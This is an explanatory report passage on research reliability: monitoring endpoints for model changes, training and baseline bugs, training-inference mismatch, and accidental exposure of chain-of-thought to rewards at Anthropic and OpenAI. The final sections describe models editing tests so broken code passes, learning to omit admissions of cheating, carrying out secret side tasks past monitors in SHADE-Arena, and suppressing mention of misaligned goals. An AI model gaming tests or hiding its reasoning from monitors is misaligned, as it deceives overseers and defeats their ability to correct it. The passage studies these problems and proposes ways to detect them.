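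With attestation, any change to the recorded configuration produces a different code, so a provider could not hide a model switch even by tuning the new model to imitate the old one on every known probe. But a harmless software patch also changes the code, so attestation cannot show whether a change matters. It also covers only what the provider includes in the record. For example, the provider can change a content filter that runs outside the protected environment without changing the code.

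The main obstacle to attestation is that the provider has to cooperate. The provider needs suitable hardware, a system for managing keys and considerable engineering work. Ristea and Mavroudis note that users must also trust the provider to set up the system honestly, and that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole process. They consider attestation most suitable for regulation, where providers have a reason to take part, and external testing more suitable for research.

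Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove, without revealing the weights, that it ran a particular model, but they are still too slow for ordinary use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use less computation by checking outputs against a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. This removes most of the sampling noise, but again the auditor needs the copy and the seed.

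### A monitoring plan for a six-week study

Suppose a team is comparing two prompts on one commercial endpoint for 42 days and interleaves the requests. The endpoint returns text but no log probabilities. The following plan would add little to the cost.

Before the study, the team finds five border inputs for which the model's answers split fairly evenly between two tokens. It collects 50 replies to each, spread over a week so that the reference includes the endpoint's normal variation between servers and times of day. It also sets aside 400 questions from the same source as the study's own and runs them once with the study's exact settings. The team writes down the alarm rules and what it will do after an alarm, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the results.

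Every day, the team sends each border input three times at temperature zero, 15 requests in all. It treats the result as a possible alarm if at least four of the five inputs each give the same token all three times. If the ties are evenly balanced, this would happen by chance on about 1.6% of days, or less than once in the whole study. It will happen more often if the ties are uneven, so the team should estimate the rate by repeatedly drawing three replies per input from its reference sample.

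Every week, the team reruns the 400 questions and compares accuracy, refusals and reply length with the first run. This check is the most expensive part of the plan, but also the most closely related to the study's outcome.

Repeated testing needs a correction. If the team ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 42 independent tests would be 1 − 0.95<sup>42</sup>, or 88%. The team therefore uses the daily check only as a screen. After an alarm, the team collects 50 new replies to each border input over several hours and compares them with the reference in a label-shuffling test. It confirms the change only if the *p*-value is below 0.05/42, or about 0.0012. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false confirmation during the study to at most 5%, provided the reference reflects the endpoint's normal variation. The team needs about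 10,000 shuffles, since 1,000 are too few to estimate such a small *p*-value well.

The six weekly comparisons each need a significance threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. If accuracy is around 80% and the team treats the runs as independent, the standard error of a difference is 2.8 points, and only a change of at least about 7.5 points would be significant. Comparing the same questions one by one is more sensitive. If 10% of the questions switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, the standard error is 1.6 points and a change of about 4.2 points is enough. The weekly check will still miss smaller shifts, which could matter if the study's main effect is only two or three points.

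If either check confirms a change, the team takes these steps:

1. It rules out a cause on its own side, such as a new version of the harness, a different account or an aggregator that has switched providers. It also checks the provider's changelog.
2. It immediately runs the 400 questions again, to see whether the change affects tasks like those in the study.
3. It keeps all the data and records the last clean check and the first alarm. Replies from between the two could belong to either version.
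4. It estimates the difference between the two prompts separately before and after the change, and tests whether the two estimates differ.
5. It collects a new reference sample, and new border inputs if the old ones no longer produce ties, so that it can detect a second change.

If the two estimates agree, the team can combine them and report the change. But an estimate from a short period may be too imprecise to reveal a disagreement, so the team should also report both intervals. If the estimates clearly differ, the team should report them separately, or collect enough new data on both prompts to support a claim about the current version.

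If six weeks pass without an alarm, the team should report which checks it ran, how often it ran them, and how large a change they could have detected. The team can say that it detected no change, but 15 requests a day are not enough to establish that the model did not change.

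## Bugs in training and baseline code

When researchers study a training method, they produce the model themselves. If their code has a bug, they may test a different model from the one their paper describes.

In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. It then computes a gradient, the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss, and the optimizer makes the change. This process tolerates many mistakes. A gradient computed from half the data, or with too much emphasis on some of it, usually still lowers the loss, so the run finishes and the model writes sensible text. If the method is new, researchers have no earlier result to compare with, so they don't know that a correct run would have scored, say, five points higher.

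### The gradient-accumulation error

Gradient accumulation lets researchers train on larger batches than their hardware can hold. The software splits a batch into mini-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* documentation, four mini-batches of eight texts act as one batch of 32.

The two should be equivalent, but for years several popular libraries averaged the loss incorrectly. Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct loss is the average over all the tokens:

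(20 + 90) / (10 + 90) = 1.1

The faulty code averaged each mini-batch separately and then took the mean of the two averages:

(20/10 + 90/90) / 2 = 1.5

The gradient has the same error. The correct calculation gives every token a weight of 1/100. The faulty one gives each token in the short mini-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long mini-batch a weight of 1/180. A token in the short mini-batch therefore has nine times as much influence, and the model learns more from short texts than the researchers intended.

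Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) reports that one person noticed the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, split the same batch of 16 texts into different numbers of mini-batches and found that the reported loss was higher when there were more of them. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day later, confirmed that the company's own training software was affected and announced a fix.

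Unsloth also offered a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that short and long texts have the same average total loss. If the 10 tokens in the example had a total loss of 5, the faulty average would be 0.75, below the correct 0.95.

Some libraries took much longer to fix the error. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) report that the training library verl corrected it in November 2025, and that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026. The researchers submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. Fireworks AI, which sells access to training software, now lets users set the divisor, which defaults to the number of tokens.

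Limozin and colleagues trace the error to code written for pre-training, where software packs texts into blocks of equal length and the two averages agree. The lengths almost always differ in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The same error can arise without gradient accumulation if several processors each average their own loss before combining the results.

### A bug that weakened only the baseline

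Limozin and colleagues also found a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use to save memory. The bug affected an option that keeps the optimizer in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. From September 2024, this option passed on only the gradient of the first mini-batch and silently dropped the rest, so when a batch was split into eight, the model learned from only an eighth of the data.

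The bug distorted research on "mixed-policy" methods, which combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage. Researchers compared these methods with the standard ones, SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They ran the new methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but at least one team had trained its SFT baseline in OpenRLHF with the faulty option. Other teams either copied that baseline or probably had the same problem.

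Limozin and colleagues fixed the two bugs separately and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version of the code. These are average scores on six tests:

| Training code for the SFT baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3% |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| verl, as an independent check | 53.8% |

LUFFY, one of the mixed-policy methods, averages 52.7% on these six tests, according to its developers. That is 4.4 points above the faulty baseline but 1.3 points below the corrected one.

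SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. However, SRFT scored higher on three tests of science and general knowledge, with 62.5% against 59.9%.

SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason: its developers used a learning rate a tenth of the other teams', a larger batch and a different schedule. Limozin and colleagues trained baselines with both sets of settings, which averaged 48.3% with SRFT's and 53.8% with the other teams'. Against the stronger baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT on the tests in the table shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

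On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the standard approach beat the best mixed-policy method by 43.7% to 21.5%. Earlier researchers had used a simplified prompt for this model because they thought it could not follow the full one. After correct SFT, it followed the full prompt without trouble, so its apparent inability was probably due to poor training. Some of the Llama scores in this comparison come from papers that used the simplified prompt, which may account for part of the gap.

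The evidence is also weaker for some papers than for others. The developers of one method, ReLIFT, had not released their exact SFT configuration, and those of another, HPT, had not described theirs in detail, so Limozin and colleagues assumed that both configurations had the same faults. They also note that a mixed-policy stage might still help if added after proper SFT.

### Code-level choices in PPO and TRPO

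A method can differ from its description even when the code has no bugs. The classic study of this problem, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), examined two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and its successor PPO (proximal policy optimization).

TRPO and PPO both train a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and both are designed to keep each update small. TRPO directly limits the average change in the policy. PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so that pushing the ratio beyond a set range does not improve the training objective. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

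Engstrom and colleagues found nine further features in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or left out. The code rescaled rewards, for example, set the initial weights in a special way, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. The TRPO baselines lacked these features. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms with and without them on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and trained at least 80 agents for each average reward:

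| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points. When neither algorithm has the extra features, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 and 88 on the other two tasks. When both have them, PPO trails by 224 points on Humanoid and leads by 242 and 47 on the other two. Adding the features to either algorithm raised its reward on every task, by 132 to 557 points.

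Unequal tuning may partly explain the Humanoid result. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of features for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO. Their broader conclusion, that the features mattered more than the choice of algorithm, doesn't depend on that one result.

They also tested PPO without clipping, using a combination of the other features chosen by search. This version scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping and none of those features. Clipping was therefore not essential to PPO's success, although the algorithm was known for it.

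### Clipping in language-model training

Clipping has since caused a similar puzzle in language models. Many researchers use GRPO to train models to reason. GRPO is a relative of PPO that generates several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

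Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues traced the gain from these rewards to the clipping term, which can reinforce behaviors the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as code without running it, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which either don't tend to reason in code or benefit less from it.

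Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a bias of this kind in a much simpler problem. They had algorithms choose between two actions that were equally good on average. Plain REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected in training, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action was initially more likely. Results reported for "reinforcement learning with random rewards" may therefore reflect a property of GRPO. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link surprising results like these to how well the model already suits the task.

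### Baselines scored too low

Researchers can also understate a baseline when they evaluate it. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models:

- *Spurious Rewards*
- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*
- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*
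- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers*
- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

They argued that most of the seven had significantly underreported the model's performance before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured baseline. The likely causes included unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and answer extraction that missed correct answers. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score just by teaching the model the expected format.

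*Spurious Rewards* reported a baseline of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while a standardised test gave 64.3%. Training with random rewards added 21.4 points and brought the model to about 70%, only 6 points above the higher baseline. Training with correct rewards brought it to about 78%, or 14 points above that baseline.

But this calculation mixes two test procedures. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not rerun the trained models. A better prompt or extraction rule might have raised the score after training too, in which case some or all of the original gain would remain. Settling this requires testing both versions of the model under the same improved settings.

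*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, discusses the problem of varying baselines. The team said its results held across several prompts, and it released its code and models. It also found that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, a larger gain than from any of the established prompts it tried.

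This finding supports both sides. Random rewards may well produce a gain under several fixed prompts, as the team claims. But a nonsense prompt produces nearly as large a gain without changing any weights, so the higher score is poor evidence that training taught the model to reason. The current version of *Spurious Rewards* warns that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability.

The 64.3% figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran many trained models alongside their baselines. They used the same software for every model, gave each one a suitable prompt and sampling settings, and repeated each test three or ten times. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, so they still showed gains of 12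 to 15 points under fair testing. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%.

The rerun did not reproduce other claims, including the gains of 10 to 15% reported for the Open-RS models, which were trained from a small DeepSeek model. The original model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Repeated runs of these models had standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points, so the differences could easily be noise. Of the reinforcement-learning methods applied to that small model, only DeepScaleR produced robust gains across the tests.

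### Different software for sampling and training

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates answers quickly, and a training engine then computes the gradient. Both load the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token. In practice, the probabilities can differ because the two engines differ in the order of their arithmetic and other details, as serving engines do.

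Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this violates the assumption in on-policy training that the model learns from its own answers. In effect, the trainer updates a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers.

The average difference is tiny. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured 0.0008 nats (natural-log units) per token for standard vLLM. But a few tokens can differ far more. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the largest gaps in log probability were close to 1.0, meaning one engine assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

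That study also measured the effect on training. Its researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, that matches the trainer's probabilities exactly, and compared it with vLLM while keeping everything else the same. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved at first, but after step 280 its reward on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, a collapse that would not have shown up in a run stopped at step 250. With VeXact, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.534.

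A mismatch can also lower the final score without making training collapse. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), a model trained on GSM8K solved 73% of problems on the first attempt when the training and inference engines matched, and 60% under ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many components. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a small rounding difference can make the two engines choose different components, and the error then spreads through the rest of the calculation.

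The usual correction is importance sampling. If the trainer gives a token a probability of *p* and the inference engine gives it *q*, the software multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient by

*k* = *p* / *q*

A token with a probability of 5% in the trainer and 2% in the inference engine is weighted by the ratio of the two, 2.5. This removes the bias for each token, given the text before it, but a few huge ratios can make training very noisy. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* therefore proposes capping the ratio, which reduces the noise but reintroduces some bias.

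The correction also depends on implementation details. Yu and colleagues designed a cap that gets tighter as the model becomes more confident in a token. For very confident tokens, the cap became finer than the precision of the stored probabilities, so the code was correcting rounding errors. They prevented this by adding a minimum value of 0.005 to the formula. Without it, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 34.8% to 29.0%. Someone reimplementing the method from a short description could easily leave out the minimum.

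Two teams could both report using GRPO and get very different results, because correct versions of GRPO can handle the mismatch differently. GRPO needs the probability that each token had when the model generated it. Some programs take this from the inference engine, while others recompute it in the trainer. In the VeXact study, a small Qwen3 model's training reward stayed near 0.93 with matched engines. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when the program used the inference engine's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when it recomputed them.

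### Which arm has the bug

As with other shared deviations, a bug in both arms may leave the comparison fair. For example, a faulty loss average might lower the scores of two similar methods by about a point each. But if researchers compare a training dataset of equal-length texts with one that mixes long and short texts, the faulty average would distort only the second. A mismatch between engines can similarly favour a new algorithm that happens to limit extreme probability ratios. The developers might conclude that the algorithm learns better in general, although it would have no advantage in a system with matched engines.

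A bug that affects only the new method usually lowers its score, and the team may abandon a good idea. Disappointing results at least give the team a reason to look for errors, so bugs that raise the score, such as reward code reading reasoning it should not have access to, are more likely to reach publication.

A bug that affects only the baseline makes the new method look better than it is. The team has little reason to investigate because the experiment appears to have worked. Other teams may then copy the published baseline results instead of running their own, as the paper on the mixed-policy method Prefix-RFT did with LUFFY's. One mistake can make several methods look successful, and the agreement between their results may seem like independent confirmation.

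### Checks that catch training bugs

Unit tests can find a bug in either arm because they check the code against a known answer instead of another method. To test gradient accumulation, a developer can process the same 16 texts as one batch and as 16 mini-batches, then check that the losses and gradients agree apart from small rounding errors. The texts must have different lengths because the faulty average gives the right answer when the lengths are equal. The developer should repeat the test with the memory-saving options used in the real run. In the DeepSpeed case, the gradient reaching the optimizer was much too small.

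For reinforcement learning, the equivalent test is to compute the probabilities of the same tokens in both the training and inference engines. The *Training Inference Mismatch* documentation for the training library Swift describes a setting that records the differences during training without changing it.

Reproducing a known result is most useful for finding bugs in the baseline. It should preferably be a result from independent software, because two runs with the same faulty library will agree. Even agreement between different set-ups can mislead. The baseline with both OpenRLHF bugs and the one with SRFT's low learning rate each averaged 48.3%, for different reasons. The match between the repaired OpenRLHF code and verl is more convincing because Limozin and colleagues had also identified the faults and checked that the loss and gradients agreed.

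A new method has no published score to reproduce. But if it adds a component to an existing method, the team can switch that component off and check that the code gives the baseline result. This tests the shared code and can reveal hidden differences between the baseline and the new method, but it can't find a bug inside the new component. The component needs its own unit tests, ideally against a second implementation that someone else wrote from the paper.

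Correct code can still produce an unfair comparison if the team tunes only its own method. The team should give each arm a similar budget for trying learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and report how many it tried. Using identical settings for both arms can also be unfair, because different methods may need different learning rates. In the SRFT case, better training settings raised the baseline by 5.5 points, about as much as fixing both bugs did in OpenRLHF.

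Released code lets outsiders look for faults that the team's own tests missed. It should come with the exact configuration and library versions, since the DeepSpeed bug appeared only with a particular option. Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the trained weights and the model's individual replies. Others can then use the replies to check whether the scoring was fair, and use the weights to test the model under the same settings before and after training.

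## Model reasoning exposed to the reward by mistake

Most training bugs matter because they change how well a model performs. A bug that lets the reward depend on a model's chain of thought may instead make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing, without changing its performance.

Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In an OpenAI experiment, an agent had to complete a partly written program so that all its unit tests passed. Sometimes the agent subverted the tests instead, and a monitor that could read its reasoning, actions and final output was very good at flagging this.

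Such a monitor is useful only if the model writes down what it is planning. Some developers therefore base the reward on the model's actions and answers and try to keep the reasoning out of it. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. This practice excludes only rewards that depend on what the reasoning says. Reinforcement learning still changes the reasoning, because a high reward makes the whole output more likely, including the reasoning that led to the answer.

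### How the reasoning reaches the reward

In reinforcement learning, each task belongs to an environment, which includes the tools the model can use and the code that computes the reward. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and answer as one stream of text, separated by markers, and the software should remove the reasoning before it calls the reward code. If an environment passes on the whole stream, or its rule for removing the reasoning doesn't recognise a new model's markers, the reward code receives the reasoning too. This doesn't cause a crash, because the code still receives text and returns a number.

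The effect depends on how the reward is calculated. Unit tests run on the finished code will probably give the same result. A rule that searches for the correct number might find it in the reasoning and reward a wrong answer. A grader, a language model that reads and scores the transcript, can be influenced by anything in the reasoning, including an admission of cheating.

Suppose a model fails to fix a bug in four attempts and each time edits the test so that the broken code passes. In two of the attempts, its reasoning includes the sentence "I'll change the test instead." A grader that sees only the final result gives all four attempts a reward of 1. GRPO then favours none of them, because none beats the group's average. A grader that also sees the reasoning gives 0 to the two attempts that include the sentence. The average falls to 0.5, and training favours the other two. The model learns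 to leave out the sentence but goes on editing the test.

If the model had also fixed the bug honestly in some attempts, training would have favoured those attempts too. The same grader can therefore make cheating rarer and the remaining cheating harder to detect.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview. The company states that it does not train against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. First, it selected some transcripts from earlier models for supervised training using filters that had access to the reasoning. Second, a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes.

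The error occurred in training on tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not explain in this passage how it found the error, and it redacted some of the text.

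Anthropic also did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but it considered it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. Elsewhere in the update, it argues that it had not fine-tuned a model to measure the limits of this ability because training directly against a monitor that can read the reasoning would make the model unrealistically good at keeping secrets. A grader given the reasoning by mistake may apply a weaker form of the same training pressure.

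Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the chain of thought was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The exposure of its reasoning to the reward could have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. Only a comparison with a version trained without the error could separate the two explanations.

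In the other test, the company replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. This suggests that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves out things that a grader might penalise.

The safety research group Redwood Research found two further cases in Anthropic's earlier reports. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), the group describes a previous error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process at that point.

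The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed to this kind of oversight. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought, and credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with helping to clarify the matter. It is hard to call this a deviation when there was no clear plan, but it makes the "continued practice" in the Opus 4.5 report less reassuring.

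Anthropic revised its figures in a risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning:

- 0.2% for Opus 4.6
- 5.1% for Mythos Preview
- 1.4% for Opus 4.7
- 0.27% for Opus 4.8
- 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, perhaps because the new one covers only episodes that Anthropic used for training. But the problem affected more models than the company disclosed in April. Anthropic also admitted that it found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. A news item on Webull, a trading platform, describes the 2.7% as a lower bound and reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

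According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, meaning how well someone reading the model's reasoning can tell what it is doing. The evidence is the SHADE-Arena results. In April, the company had said only that an effect was plausible.

### OpenAI's graders

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake, and shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publishing them. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders could read the reasoning of several recent OpenAI models during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the problem by building an automated system to detect such exposure and running it on past training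 runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and gave two lines of evidence. First, graders that could see the reasoning agreed on the reward with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.

The second concerned the trained models. A score OpenAI uses to measure monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found no effect on this score. Retraining is the more direct test because it compares the affected model with one trained without the fault. But OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the result for one model may not carry over to the other.

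Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and considered the evidence good enough to rule out a large, easily measured effect. It objected that both tests could miss a small or rare effect. For example, if two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison could easily miss another 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

A rare effect could also do damage. In Redwood Research's hypothetical scenario, the model mentions a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all episodes in which the reward changes is then

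0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. (The review prints 1.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is ten times too large.) Over the course of training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score does too.

Whether 15 episodes in a million are enough to teach this depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalised episodes would contain about 150 million. The review argues that even the affected fraction of the run could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The corrected fraction weakens this argument, but training runs at leading companies may be large enough for it to still hold.

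OpenAI had some evidence against the scenario. It had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and all but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties, but pointed out that training may change others at a different speed. For example, a model might stop mentioning bad intentions long before it starts to sound more confident.

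OpenAI staff told the reviewers that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the exposure had raised, and tentatively put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of misalignment at 3%. Both figures are judgements. The reviewers also noted that such a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning when trying to carry it out. The main loss would be earlier evidence of its harmful goals.

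Readers' trust in OpenAI also affects how convincing they find the evidence. The company added important details after seeing an early version of the review, but some of its claims still rested on evidence it had not shared. Redwood Research found the conclusion very reasonable if the unshared evidence supports it, but not at all convincing if OpenAI chose what to report to reassure people.

### Finding the exposure by sampling

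An obvious way to find an exposure is to read exactly what the reward code receives. Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% fault, provided the person reading them knew to look for exposed reasoning. If a share *p* of episodes is exposed, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>.

For the 8% fault, this is 1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.9%. For a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes, it is 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1%. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

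| Case | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 77.9% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18.1% | about 1,500 |
| Anthropic's target for new controls | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1.0% | about 30,000 |

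Redwood Research thought a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4.6, this now looks too optimistic. If only 0.2% of its episodes were exposed, someone inspecting 100 episodes would have had an 82% chance of finding no exposed ones.

Redwood Research suggests auditing especially influential parts of training separately, since the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training. This can make a concentrated fault easier to find. If all the exposed episodes fell in the last 1% of a run, a fault affecting 0.01% of the whole run would affect 1% of that stage, and a team that sampled 100 episodes from that stage would have a 63% chance of finding it.

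It also helps to sample from every environment. Exposure usually comes from a particular environment's code, so its episodes are likely to be all exposed or all clean. Reading one or two inputs from each environment would catch a consistent fault, even in an environment that supplies very few episodes. Redwood Research speculates that several groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that every environment hid the reasoning. It estimates that a fairly reliable checking process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

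### Changing only the reasoning

A stronger test, also proposed by Redwood Research, is to replace the chain of thought in a finished episode with different text, leave the actions and the answer unchanged, and compute the reward again. If the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, it should stay the same. Software can repeat this for thousands of episodes in every environment, so nobody has to read them.

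The replacement test measures the reasoning's influence on the reward, while reading a sample shows only whether the reasoning was present. Reward code that receives the reasoning but doesn't use it puts no pressure on the chain of thought, so it would pass the replacement test, but it would fail an inspection.

If the replacement text is a harmless paraphrase, a grader that reacts only to admissions of bad intent would probably give the same score, and the test would miss the situation that Redwood describes. The tester should therefore add the kind of sentence that a monitor would need to see, such as a plan to edit the tests, and check whether it lowers the score. Waiting for the model to write such sentences itself would be much less efficient, since a well-behaved model may hardly ever do so.

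Graders can also give different scores to the same text. The tester needs to grade some unchanged episodes twice to find out how much the scores normally vary. Suppose the random variation has a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, and the tester grades 400 episodes once with the original reasoning and once with the replacement. The standard error of the average difference is

√(2 / 400) ≈ 0.07 points,

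so the test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points.

Much smaller effects remain hard to find. Redwood Research also considers a grader whose score moves by one point in only 1% of episodes. If the change is always in the same direction, the average shift is 0.01 points, and detecting it with the same reliability would take about 157,000 episodes. If the grader always gave the same score to identical text, any difference would come from the reasoning, and about 300 episodes would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such difference.

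### Which claims the exposure affects

When a developer discloses a deviation, readers need evidence of how it affects the specific claim they are considering. A coding score for Mythos Preview still fairly describes how well the released model writes code, because the exposure was part of how Anthropic trained that model and the benchmark's unit tests do not depend on whether the reasoning is candid.

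Exposing the reasoning to the reward could much more easily undermine a claim that the model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at sabotage. Unchanged average monitorability only partly supports this claim, because a model could stop mentioning a few important things while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A better test would look for concealment when the model has something to hide, and compare the results with those from a version trained without the exposure.

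Redwood Research observes that Anthropic did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring in its overall risk assessment. Exposing the reasoning to the reward could therefore weaken one argument for the model's safety while leaving others largely intact.

Researchers also can't use Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Thinking for a clean test of whether reasoning stays informative when the reward ignores it, because both models had reasoning exposed to the reward. Comparing the two companies' models doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think accidental exposure is the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in their answers, which the reward is supposed to judge, and the resulting habits may spread to the chain of thought.

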